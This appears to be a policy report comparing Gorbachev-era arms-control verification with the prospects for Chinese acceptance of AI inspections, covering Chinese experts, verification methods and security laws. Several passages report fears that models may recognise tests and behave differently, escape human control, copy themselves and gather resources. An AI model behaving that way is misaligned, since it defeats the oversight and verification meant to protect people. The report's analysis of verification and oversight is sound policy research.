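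If Xi names an heir in 2027, the heir would probably spend the next five years as an apprentice, with little reason to propose anything daring. Czin observes that, apart from Xi and his predecessor, every heir in the history of the People's Republic ended up dead, purged, arrested or marginalised. Foreign governments would also learn little from the heir's speeches. Gorbachev rose as a protégé of Andropov, a former KGB chief, and the old men who chose him did not foresee what he would do. Wu, in *How Will the Next Generation of Chinese Leaders Reconcile Effective Governance*, expects officials born in the 1970s to rise quickly around the congress, but leaves open whether the Party will choose them for competence or for loyalty. An heir who took over in 2032 could come to accept inspections, but they would start later in the 2030s. If Xi handed over his titles but kept the final say, as Deng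 Xiaoping did in the 1980s, the prospects for inspections would be much the same as if he had stayed.

A contested succession would follow if Xi died, fell seriously ill or lost power before settling on a successor. In the Asia Society's *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma*, Thomas predicts that Xi will probably rule until he dies, and lists an elite rebellion and a coup among the other ways his rule could end. Rivals would need support from the army and the security services, which have the most to lose from foreign inspectors, so none of them would want to look soft on espionage. Still, power struggles have sometimes led to sudden openings. Stalin's heirs accepted an armistice in Korea less than five months after his death in 1953, while they were still competing for power. After Mao died in September 1976, Deng took a little over two years to displace Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng,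 and begin opening the economy. Thomas thinks China after Xi could become more militaristic or adopt a more positive diplomacy.

Gorbachev was in a hurry, yet American inspectors reached Soviet missile bases only 40 months after he took office. That is a rough limit on how fast any new leader could move. At that pace, Xi's successor would have to be in power by August 2029 for foreign inspectors to enter Chinese data centres by the end of 2032. An orderly handover will not happen by then unless Xi leaves early.

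## Advisers and scientists who argue for verification

If Xi Jinping ever considers AI inspections, someone will probably have suggested them to him first. Gorbachev had advisers who could do that, including the Party officials Anatoly Chernyaev and Alexander Yakovlev and the physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev. A small group of Chinese experts now argues publicly for checks on AI, but there is little sign that Xi listens to them.

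### The people around Gorbachev

Yakovlev was ambassador to Canada when Gorbachev toured farms there in 1983, and the two men got on. Yakovlev returned to Moscow that year to run a research institute on the world economy, and by June 1987 he was a full member of the Politburo. About a week before the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, Chernyaev, urged Gorbachev to set aside the cautious proposals officials had drafted and surprise Reagan with bolder ones.

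The physicists knew more about the technical side. Velikhov was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Sagdeev ran its Space Research Institute. Both were leading members of the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace, Against the Nuclear Threat, founded in 1983. The committee met American physicists regularly. It studied Reagan's planned missile defence and concluded that cheap decoys could defeat it, so Moscow didn't need its own. Americans had reason to see the committee as propaganda, because it had the Soviet government's approval and criticised American weapons far more than Soviet ones.

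Their proposals also had a precedent. At a 1962 Pugwash conference on nuclear dangers, Soviet and American scientists suggested that each state allow sealed automatic earthquake detectors on its territory to police a test ban. Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such detectors. The limited ban of 1963 did not need them, and the idea went unused for 23 years.

### American instruments in Kazakhstan

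Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a complete ban. In May 1986 Velikhov held a workshop in Moscow on how to verify a ban. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, attended and proposed that the NRDC monitor the test sites itself.

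On 28 May the NRDC and the Soviet Academy signed an agreement for three seismic stations around the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan and three around the American site in Nevada. The US government was not a party, and the NRDC raised the money privately. By most accounts Velikhov signed before he had full approval and then needed Gorbachev's backing against the military's objections. In the second week of July, American seismologists led by a team from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California had the first station running at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the test site. They added two more, at Bayanaul and Karasu.

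The stations recorded earthquakes, mine blasts and background vibrations in the ground. The bedrock was very quiet and carried high-frequency waves a long way, so instruments inside the country could detect much smaller explosions than instruments abroad could. In 1987 Soviet engineers set off chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tonnes to calibrate the network.

The measurements also bore on the Reagan administration's claim that Moscow had probably broken a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, *Y*, from its seismic magnitude, *m*, using the formula *m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*, where *b* is about 0.75 and *a* depends on the rock. Hard, cold rock like that under Semipalatinsk weakens the waves less than the rock under Nevada, so *a* is higher at Semipalatinsk. If the difference is 0.35, which is within the range seismologists found, using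 the Nevada value would overestimate a Soviet test's yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three. A permitted test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440. The Kazakh data supported seismologists who had been saying that Washington's estimates were too high.

The access had strict limits. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during each test, so the network could not check the tests themselves. Washington also fell behind on its half of the bargain because it at first attached conditions to the Soviet scientists' visas.

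### What the project changed

Until July 1986, American officials could say that Moscow would never let foreigners monitor its nuclear test site from Soviet soil. The first monitoring station started work there that month. A month later, the House of Representatives voted to stop funding tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union also stopped them and accepted monitoring on its territory. Congress dropped the measure before the Reykjavik summit, but the officials' argument was now weaker.

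The project gave Gorbachev a low-risk way to try foreign monitoring. The stations were well outside the test site, the visitors were academics, and he could have sent them home at any time. Soviet negotiators in Stockholm accepted inspections about seven weeks after the Karkaralinsk station began recording. There is no good evidence that the station caused that decision, but by then foreigners with recording equipment were already working in a closed region without harm to Soviet security.

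The two governments followed the scientists' example in 1988. That August a Soviet team measured an American nuclear test in Nevada, and in September an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, 26 months after the first private station opened. The NRDC and the Academy went further in July 1989, when American scientists held a radiation detector over a missile launcher on the cruiser *Slava*, in the Black Sea, and confirmed that there was a nuclear warhead inside.

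The seismic project was not a turn by this report's definition, because a private group ran it. It mainly let Gorbachev, who was already inclined to open up, find out what would happen if he did. Velikhov could offer him that because he had American partners he knew, had equipment ready to install, and could reach Gorbachev when the military objected.

### What Chinese experts propose

The fullest Chinese argument for verifying AI comes from Dong Ting, an associate professor at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (August 2026), Dong says that cooperation should come before trust, as it did in Cold War arms control, contrary to the usual advice. Dong wants checks on AI to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed".

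Dong wants third parties to test a model's most dangerous abilities before its release, including writing attack code and deceiving people. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Outsiders could verify these facts cryptographically without seeing the model's weights. All of these checks are level 4, meaning they don't require entry to a site. Dong mentions on-site inspections only as something the Cold War powers did, so even this proposal is one step short of what Gorbachev accepted.

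Dong also complains that American institutions write the safety standards for American products, and that firms and governments decide who may use models like Mythos according to political camp. But Dong concedes Washington's main point, that a safety pledge without outside checks reassures nobody. Dong acknowledges that such checks are difficult because models are opaque, developers update them quickly, and a model, unlike a missile, may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

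Other experts ask for less. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises what several of them wrote around the May summit. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and methods of testing models, provided the exchange is mutual. She writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had drawn up alone. Her position would rule out one-sided inspections but not reciprocal ones. She adds that global AI governance must include the Global South, which could complicate a bilateral agreement because other states might ask to join the inspection teams.

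Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and prefers narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a channel for reporting incidents. One reason she gives is that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants other nuclear powers to join the 2024 agreement that humans should control nuclear weapons, and he wants more detailed rules on how to assess and control the risks. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026), Sun calls the 2024 talks in Geneva "a cautious but meaningful step". He does not expect a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems, so he wants the two countries to agree on red lines.

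Xiao, Sun and Dong work at the same centre, CISS, which has run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) collects essays by participants. According to its Chinese edition, the dialogue has produced 14 rounds of talks and three glossaries of AI terms from each side. None of the five essays, published in June, has verification in its title, and Dong's is about disinformation. The group seems to have taken up verification only in the second half of 2026.

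### The Safe AI Forum paper

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit that organises meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists, published a paper by twelve authors from both sides. They include Wang Dong, an international relations scholar at Peking University; Lu Chuanying, who also wrote for the CISS collection; and Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist who has studied how the United States helped rival states prevent nuclear accidents.

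Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, draw on past cooperation to ask what the two countries could verify about each other's AI. They first turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, "developers should test for dangerous abilities" would have to become something like "this company ran these tests on this model before this date, and here are the results". They then discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary and which roughly correspond to methods other researchers have proposed.

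| Approach | Methods that fit the name | Would foreigners have to enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Auditors, inspectors and staff interviews | Often, though auditors could examine some records from abroad |
| Proof-based | Cryptographic proof that a test or computation took place as declared | Seldom, once both sides trust the equipment |
| Infrastructure-based | Features in chips, and sensors on power supplies and network cables | Probably, to install and check the devices |

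Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing and will need to involve public authorities and companies. They therefore present the paper as groundwork for a time when more capable systems may call for "more ambitious approaches", and it does not commit either government to anything.

They also discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, had already singled out verification research as especially suitable for rivals to work on together. A method for proving that a test took place does little to help a competitor build a stronger model, whereas joint work on the models themselves might.

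In the 1990s American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on arms control verification and the protection of nuclear material, and in July 1998 they demonstrated methods for guarding and accounting for such material at an institute in Beijing. American fears of espionage ended the programme within a year, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing warhead designs. Chinese scientists and officials had been willing to work with foreigners on verification. A joint AI programme could also face accusations of espionage from either side.

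### "Development is paramount"

Gao Wen, one of China's most senior AI scientists, took a different position at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, eight days after the Safe AI Forum paper appeared. He directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI. Responding to calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down frontier AI, he said that "development is paramount", according to a South China Morning Post report of 3 December summarised in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as adding that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another".

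Gao argued against a slowdown, which is a separate question from verification. He accepted limits on systems that could go beyond their design or rewrite their own goals, and applying those limits would require testing models. But without a slowdown or a cap on training, inspectors would have much less to check. His position therefore leaves room for the tests Dong describes but removes most of the reason to count chips.

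The other speakers were more open to cooperation. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI strategy, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace of development, but he also called for mandatory incident reporting. He said the two governments should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Xue Lan, the dean of Tsinghua's institute for AI governance, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. If he is right, a government cannot rely on what its companies declare, which is one of the better arguments for independent checks.

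Chinese experts quoted in state media are often more hostile. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), Qi Xijia of Global Times cites experts who describe the whole American debate about slowing AI development as an effort to contain China. An adviser who proposed inspections to enforce a slowdown would first have to answer that charge.

### Who reaches the leadership

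The Politburo holds regular study sessions at which an academic lectures China's leaders on a subject they have chosen. Gao Wen lectured on AI in October 2018. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University spoke at the next session on AI, in April 2025, and Xi afterwards called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Xi told a study session for Party leaders that the technology must not "spiral out of control".

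So somebody has persuaded Xi that AI carries serious risks, and Chinese safety researchers may have helped. In 2024 Xi also wrote a public letter to Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua who has joined Western scientists in calling for verifiable limits on AI, but the letter praised Yao's work in training students. Xi could worry about AI and still want only Chinese officials to deal with it, and nothing in the public record of these sessions suggests that anyone raised foreign checks.

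| Expert | Highest level proposed | Public evidence of access to the leadership |
|---|---|---|
| Dong Ting | 4: independent tests and tamper-evident records | None |
| Cai Cuihong | 3: mutual exchange of incident reports and testing methods | None |
| Xiao Qian | 3: technical exchanges on testing | Indirect, through former officials at CISS |
| Gong Ke | 2: agreed rules for reporting incidents | Heads a strategy institute |
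| Sun Chenghao | 1: more detailed rules on human control | Indirect, through former officials at CISS |
| Gao Wen | None | Politburo lecture in 2018; national advisory committee |

Six people are too few to prove a pattern, and scholars in China often send officials private reports that outsiders never see. Still, the expert with the best documented access has proposed no foreign checks, and the one who has gone furthest towards verification has no public record of access.

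CISS has some connections through its founding chair, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. She is retired, however, and spent her career in the Foreign Ministry, which is not the ministry most likely to object to inspectors. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations may be more telling, because Western analysts regard that think tank as part of the Ministry of State Security. The essay, published on the day Trump landed in Beijing, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective framework. It did not propose verification, but it suggests that people close to the security services take the danger seriously.

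China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of researchers from existing institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leaders say it has official support, which Carnegie finds credible, but its exact relationship with the government is unclear. The network could introduce foreign scientists to Chinese ones, much as Velikhov's committee did, but it does not seem equipped to test or inspect models itself.

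Government researchers may also rank the risks differently. According to AI Safety in China, a state research academy for the telecoms industry gave loss of control "medium-low priority". It judged the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and recommended long-term monitoring. The academy also found that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with Chinese law, policy and values. An official who reads that assessment has little reason to accept foreign inspection now.

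### Do they speak mainly to foreigners?

Sceptics think these experts are there largely for a foreign audience. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a collection of expert comments, includes the view that Beijing's engagement on AI safety is performative. The sceptics' best evidence is the Geneva talks of 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls. Beijing could have sent some of its safety researchers, and its choice not to suggests that it wasn't listening to them.

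These experts often address foreign audiences. Dong's essay appeared in English, and Xiao described her hopes for the official dialogue in the American magazine Foreign Policy, in an article CISS reposted in September. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave one of the starkest Chinese warnings about superintelligence at the UN Security Council in 2023. Many of the statements in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the most hopeful collection of this kind, also come from international settings. MIRI, an American research institute that wants a halt to the most advanced AI, has its own reason to look for willing partners in Beijing.

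But Velikhov's committee also spoke mainly to foreigners, and its government found it useful for propaganda. It still mattered once a leader wanted what it could offer. Chinese experts who write about verification in English do so with at least the tolerance of a government that watches such contacts closely. Some of the material is also for Chinese readers, including the CISS collection and a report on AI risk for the state-run World Internet Conference, led by Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a British-based co-author of the Safe AI Forum paper.

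The sceptics seem right about the present. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings says that serious talks need a "green light from the top", which the experts cannot give. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China for the United States, said in the same discussion that arms control is the wrong framework for AI at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data. He thinks standards and guidelines are more realistic. For now the Chinese experts resemble the Soviet scientists before 1985, who had workable ideas that no leader wanted to use. They are less well placed in one respect, because Velikhov already knew Gorbachev when Gorbachev came to power, and no advocate of verification is known to have such a relationship with Xi.

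### What would show real influence

If the Chinese delegation at the next round of the official AI dialogue includes people who can discuss how to test a model or protect a log from tampering, that would be an early sign that Beijing has begun to treat the subject as more than diplomacy. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that any discussion of AI safety between the two governments will be vulnerable to disputes over access and verification that diplomats cannot easily settle alone.

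It would be stronger evidence if the government adopted the experts' word "verification", especially in a Chinese-language text for officials, such as the published summary of a Politburo study session, rather than in an English essay. Appointing one of the experts to high office could mean even more. Yakovlev had much more effect as a member of the Politburo than as the head of an institute, and a comparable move for Xiao or Xue would be hard to explain as a performance for foreigners.

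The best test would be a Chinese equivalent of Karkaralinsk. A university in Shanghai and one in California could each let the other's engineers attach power sensors and tamper-evident recorders to a few hundred chips doing ordinary academic work. The engineers would use the readings to try to tell whether the chips were training a model or running one. Neither side would reveal anything secret, and either could end the project in a day. Researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan in March 2026 to compare rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, so some of the contacts already exist.

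In China such a project would probably need approval from officials responsible for data and state security, so it would test how much influence the experts have. If the officials refused and nobody overruled them, that would show the experts have little. If somebody senior did overrule them, as Gorbachev did for Velikhov, that would be better evidence of the experts' influence than essays are.

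## Confidence, the lesson of the Soviet collapse, and security doctrine

Gorbachev and the people around him doubted the system they ran, but they did not expect anyone to attack it. Xi's government officially holds roughly the opposite view, that China's system works and the country is rising while hostile powers try to hold it down. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". Inspections looked useful and fairly safe to Gorbachev, but Xi's outlook makes them look unnecessary and dangerous. China would probably accept them only if its leaders became less confident in their system or less fearful of hostile powers.

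### How Soviet leaders lost faith

Gorbachev recalled telling his wife the night before he became leader, "We can't go on living like this." Male life expectancy had fallen from about 64 years in the mid-1960s to below 62 by 1980, and the government had stopped publishing infant mortality figures when they rose in the 1970s. In Afghanistan, about 100,000 Soviet troops were failing to defeat guerrillas. Gorbachev called the war a "bleeding wound" in February 1986, and about 15,000 Soviet soldiers had died by the time the last troops left three years later.

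Even senior leaders struggled to find out how bad things were. Around 1983 Gorbachev, already a full member of the Politburo, asked Andropov to let him see the state budget. By Gorbachev's account, Andropov laughed and told him he was asking too much.

These failures helped lead to "new thinking", the foreign policy doctrine that Gorbachev set out at the Party congress of February 1986. He argued that security had to be mutual and could not rest on arms alone. If Soviet missiles frighten the Americans, the Americans will build more of their own and keep them ready to fire at shorter notice, leaving the Soviet Union less safe. Part of the idea came from abroad. Georgy Arbatov, Moscow's best-known expert on the United States, had sat on an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme, which proposed "common security" in 1982.

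"Reasonable sufficiency" applied the same idea to the size of the armed forces. A state needed enough force to repel an attack, but not enough to launch one or to match every weapon its rivals had. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, adopted a defensive doctrine along these lines in May 1987. Soviet generals accepted the phrase but argued that "sufficient" meant equal to NATO, so military practice changed less than the doctrine implied.

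New thinking also made secrecy look less valuable. Soviet planners had treated it as a defence because it hid targets from the enemy, but it also led a frightened enemy to assume the worst. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted about missiles that nobody abroad could count, and the Americans planned hundreds of their own. By September 1961 US intelligence had concluded that he had no more than about 25 launchers for long-range missiles, but the American build-up went ahead. On this view, a country makes itself safer by letting inspectors reassure its rival.

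### China's confidence and its doubts

In January 2021 Xi told officials that time and momentum were on China's side. State media now say much the same about AI. In the Global Times article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Chen and Gu (2026) present China's role in governing AI as resting on "strength at home". Their example is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download. With 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), it is the largest open model.

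Overall performance is a better measure of ability than size, and Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. The experts Qi interviewed attribute American calls for a slowdown to the anxiety of a leader about to be caught. Chinese officials reacted similarly to Amodei's September essay. The Commerce Ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Officials who believe this would see an inspection regime as a way for a worried rival to protect its lead.

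Others in China are less confident. Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance concedes that Chinese large models still trail the most advanced American systems. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks that worry Americans. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to "also feel the risks". Xu wanted to catch up and did not treat being behind as a reason for caution.

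There is wider pessimism too. In 2024 Chinese internet users took up the phrase "the garbage time of history". In basketball, garbage time is the last minutes of a game that one team has already lost. The essayist who coined the phrase had given the late Brezhnev years as an example. State media attacked the phrase. In December 2023 the Ministry of State Security had warned against people who talked down the economy, which suggests that it saw pessimism as a threat.

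None of this shows that China's top leaders have private doubts. Outsiders in 1984 could not have shown that Soviet leaders had them either. We know what Gorbachev and Chernyaev thought mainly from notes, diaries and memoirs that appeared years later, so we can infer little from Beijing's silence.

### What the Party learned from 1991

In December 2012, a month after he became Party leader, Xi spoke to officials in Guangdong about the Soviet collapse. The Party did not publish the speech, but the journalist Gao Yu released passages from a summary circulating among officials. In that summary, Xi said the Soviet Communist Party fell because its ideals and convictions had wavered. He said it had also lost control of the army, and that when Gorbachev dissolved the party, nobody was "man enough to stand up and resist".

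An official text confirms the main points. In a January 2013 speech that the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published in 2019, Xi blamed the Soviet collapse on a lost struggle over ideology, on attacks on Lenin, Stalin and Soviet history, and on an army that no longer obeyed the Party.

The Party has taught its officials the lesson of the Soviet collapse for years. In 2006 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences made an eight-part video series for them that blamed the collapse on leaders, from Khrushchev to Gorbachev, who had abandoned Marxism. *Silent Contest*, a film made at the army's National Defence University in 2013, presented foreign foundations and academic exchanges as ways for the United States to undermine China. In 2022 Party bodies around the country showed officials another film, which blamed the collapse on "historical nihilism", the Party's term for disparaging its own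 past, and praised Vladimir Putin for restoring Stalin's reputation.

Chinese scholars once drew broader lessons from the Soviet collapse. The American political scientist David Shambaugh, who studied their work from the 1990s and early 2000s, found that they also blamed a stagnant economy, rigid dogma and the cost of the arms race. Those explanations could support the case for an arms control agreement. Xi's offers less support, because it treats openness itself as one of the causes.

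Chinese leaders see Gorbachev as a warning. Deng Xiaoping's younger son told an American acquaintance that his father thought Gorbachev "an idiot" for reforming politics before the economy. An official who proposed admitting foreign inspectors would risk being compared to Gorbachev, and opponents could stop him just by making that comparison.

### A turn that looks like strength

The comparison with Gorbachev unfairly discredits inspections. Foreign inspectors did not bring down the Soviet Union, and Xi's reported remarks do not mention the INF Treaty. Putin, who called the Soviet collapse the greatest geopolitical catastrophe of the century, also let in American inspectors. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, Russia and the United States carried out 328 inspections on each other's territory between 2011 and 2020. Most took place while Putin was president, though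 he suspended Russia's participation in 2023. A Chinese official could use Russia's example to argue that an authoritarian state can accept inspectors without loosening control at home.

Xi would still have to present accepting inspections as a victory. Two months after the Party abandoned zero-Covid, the Standing Committee similarly announced a "decisive victory" over the virus and did not admit a mistake. Gorbachev, too, first presented his promise of inspections as a bold Soviet initiative, and it came to look like weakness only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

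Beijing would probably want to propose the arrangement itself and place it under the United Nations or the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026. State television could then show Chinese inspectors entering an American data centre. The agreement might also have to avoid the word "inspection". Chinese officials would find "joint risk assessment", a term Chinese writers already use, easier to defend.

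### Holistic national security

Xi announced his own security doctrine, holistic national security, in April 2014. Its first version covered 11 fields, including politics, territory, culture and nuclear matters. The list has since grown to about 20 and now includes data and AI. Political security, which in practice means the Party's hold on power, comes first.

Gorbachev and Xi both argued that security involves much more than armies, but they drew opposite conclusions. Gorbachev thought that a state facing nuclear war and ecological disaster could not protect itself alone, so it had to cooperate with its rivals. Xi thinks that a state facing danger in every field must put every field under the Party's protection. In foreign policy, Xi also talks about "common security", as Palme's commission did, but at home his government has passed laws that an ordinary AI inspection would break.

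| Inspector's task | Chinese law in the way | What an agreement would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Count and photograph chips | State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, which also protects "work secrets": information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it leaked | A list of facts that both governments agree to release |
| Take training logs out of the country | Data Security Law of 2021, under which "important" data needs a security review before it leaves China | Analysis on site, with no copies taken |
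| Interview engineers | Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, which covers passing foreigners any data related to national security | Legal protection for the engineers as well as the inspectors |
| Record a site's exact position | Surveying and Mapping Law, under which foreigners need approval and a Chinese partner | Measurements taken jointly with the hosts |

The Soviet Union also had severe secrecy laws, but under the INF Treaty it gave inspectors protections close to those of diplomats. China's legislature could write similar exemptions when ratifying an agreement. Promises to protect Chinese staff would be harder to trust. In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that checks the backgrounds of companies, and detained five Chinese employees, who spent two years in custody. Engineers who remember that case would probably say very little to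 a foreign inspector, whatever protections the agreement included.

Access to training records could also embarrass Chinese companies. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models, or training their own systems on those models' answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless, ABC News reported. Inspectors who could search the training data might settle the dispute, so any company that has distilled American models has a reason to keep them out.

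Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, says China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. That is probably right for now, but inspectors don't need such access to count chips or check the connections between them.

### AI as a matter of sovereignty

In July 2026 the Chinese delegation gave a position paper to a United Nations meeting on the security of information technology. The paper's main principle was "digital sovereignty", which includes each country's right to choose its own AI path and products, and a rule that nobody should force a country to take sides (Tao and Sun, 2026, *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN*).

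Washington had just illustrated the argument. On 12 June it moved to bar non-US residents from Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and the company abruptly suspended access to them worldwide. Governments that relied on those models learned how quickly they could lose them.

The Chinese delegation also asked for a global system to test how dangerous large AI models are for cybersecurity, even though sovereignty is a standard argument against foreign inspectors. A state could comply with such a system by testing its own models, which would reveal little. If an international body ran the tests, China would be proposing level 4, checks without entry. American negotiators could easily find out which Beijing has in mind by asking who would do the testing.

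### The security minister's list

On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI risk in a magazine for internet regulators. Caixin links it to the national security plans in China's new five-year plan. Chen lists six risks:

1. Hostile forces use fake videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours, in a country where more than 500 million people use AI products.
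2. Models such as Mythos make it much easier to find weaknesses in software and attack Chinese infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies use AI to collect secrets, while Chinese users leak data by typing it into foreign products.
4. Some countries use export controls and closed technology to keep others behind.
5. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data disrupt public administration.
6. AI changes warfare.

Most of these dangers come from foreigners or hostile forces, and none of the six headings is about a Chinese system escaping its makers' control. That matters because Chen's ministry would have to tolerate the inspectors. Officials worried about the third risk would see a foreign team with a right to examine data centre logs as part of that risk. The second risk could give them a reason to want American laboratories inspected.

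### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published a long essay on governing AI, signed Qing Yuan. The journal's website reprinted the first part as *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* on 27 November. Qing writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also writes that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, it might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and it could even threaten human survival.

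Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects this and other reactions. Some readers may take the passage as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and the essay does not call for a slowdown. Readers also disagree about whether Qing's term, 智能爆发, means an intelligence "explosion" or a looser "burst", since Chinese writers on the subject usually use 智能爆炸 for an explosion. The dispute matters little, because the warnings about human survival and models escaping control are clear in either translation.

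In a less famous sentence that may matter more for inspections, Qing writes that these risks spread quickly across borders and that no single country can contain them alone. Gorbachev started from the same premise. Later, Qing asks states to oppose anyone who puts their own security above others', which is close to saying that security must be mutual.

But Qing does not go on to argue for verification, and the essay never mentions inspection. It defends each state's right to choose its own way of governing AI and rejects any single regulatory template. Qing says that American export controls and exclusive clubs have destroyed the trust needed for joint risk assessment and for limits on military AI. Qing proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust gradually. On the point that matters most for inspectors, the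 essay in the Party's journal thus disagrees with Dong Ting, who had argued in August that checks should come before trust.

The essay is still useful to Chinese advocates of verification. A scholar who warns a minister about AI escaping control can now cite *Qiushi*, whereas in 2023 the same warning could have sounded like American science fiction.

### What could shake Beijing's confidence in AI

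Chinese officials' fear of losing control of AI has grown steadily since 2024. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this fear through the safety frameworks issued under the internet regulator. The September 2024 version said it could not be ruled out that a future AI would gather resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later, the drafters added that a sudden leap in the AI's intelligence might come before this. According to Thorbecke, version 3.0, from September 2026, describes a "self-accelerating trend" that AI has already shown. Two months later, *Qiushi* published Qing's essay.

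So far, this fear has led China to tighten its own controls on AI. Guidelines from May 2026 require developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to be able to detect, block and recover from the agents' misbehaviour. Developers may also hire outside firms to assess their products. Anthropic has proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not. Chinese companies may also not share the regulator's fear. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, who has the impression that Chinese AI companies expect human-level AI but do not yet take superintelligence seriously.

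A sudden American lead would be a different kind of shock. Officials who believed the gap was 2.7 per cent would have to explain why an American laboratory could do something no Chinese one could. They would want to see inside that laboratory, but they would have less to offer in return, and inspections in China would reveal how far behind it was. Beijing would therefore probably begin with a crash programme, as Xu's remark about speeding up suggests, and negotiate later if the programme failed.

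### Would an AI accident open China up?

People who hope China will change course sometimes talk about an "AI Chernobyl", an accident so bad that it discredits secrecy. The Soviet response to Chernobyl gives them some support. The Soviet government said nothing until 28 April 1986, two days after the explosion and hours after Swedish instruments had detected radiation. By 8 May Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, was flying over the wrecked reactor in a Soviet helicopter. At a Politburo meeting in July, Gorbachev berated the nuclear industry for hiding its problems from the country's leaders. In August Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a long and unusually frank report on the accident.

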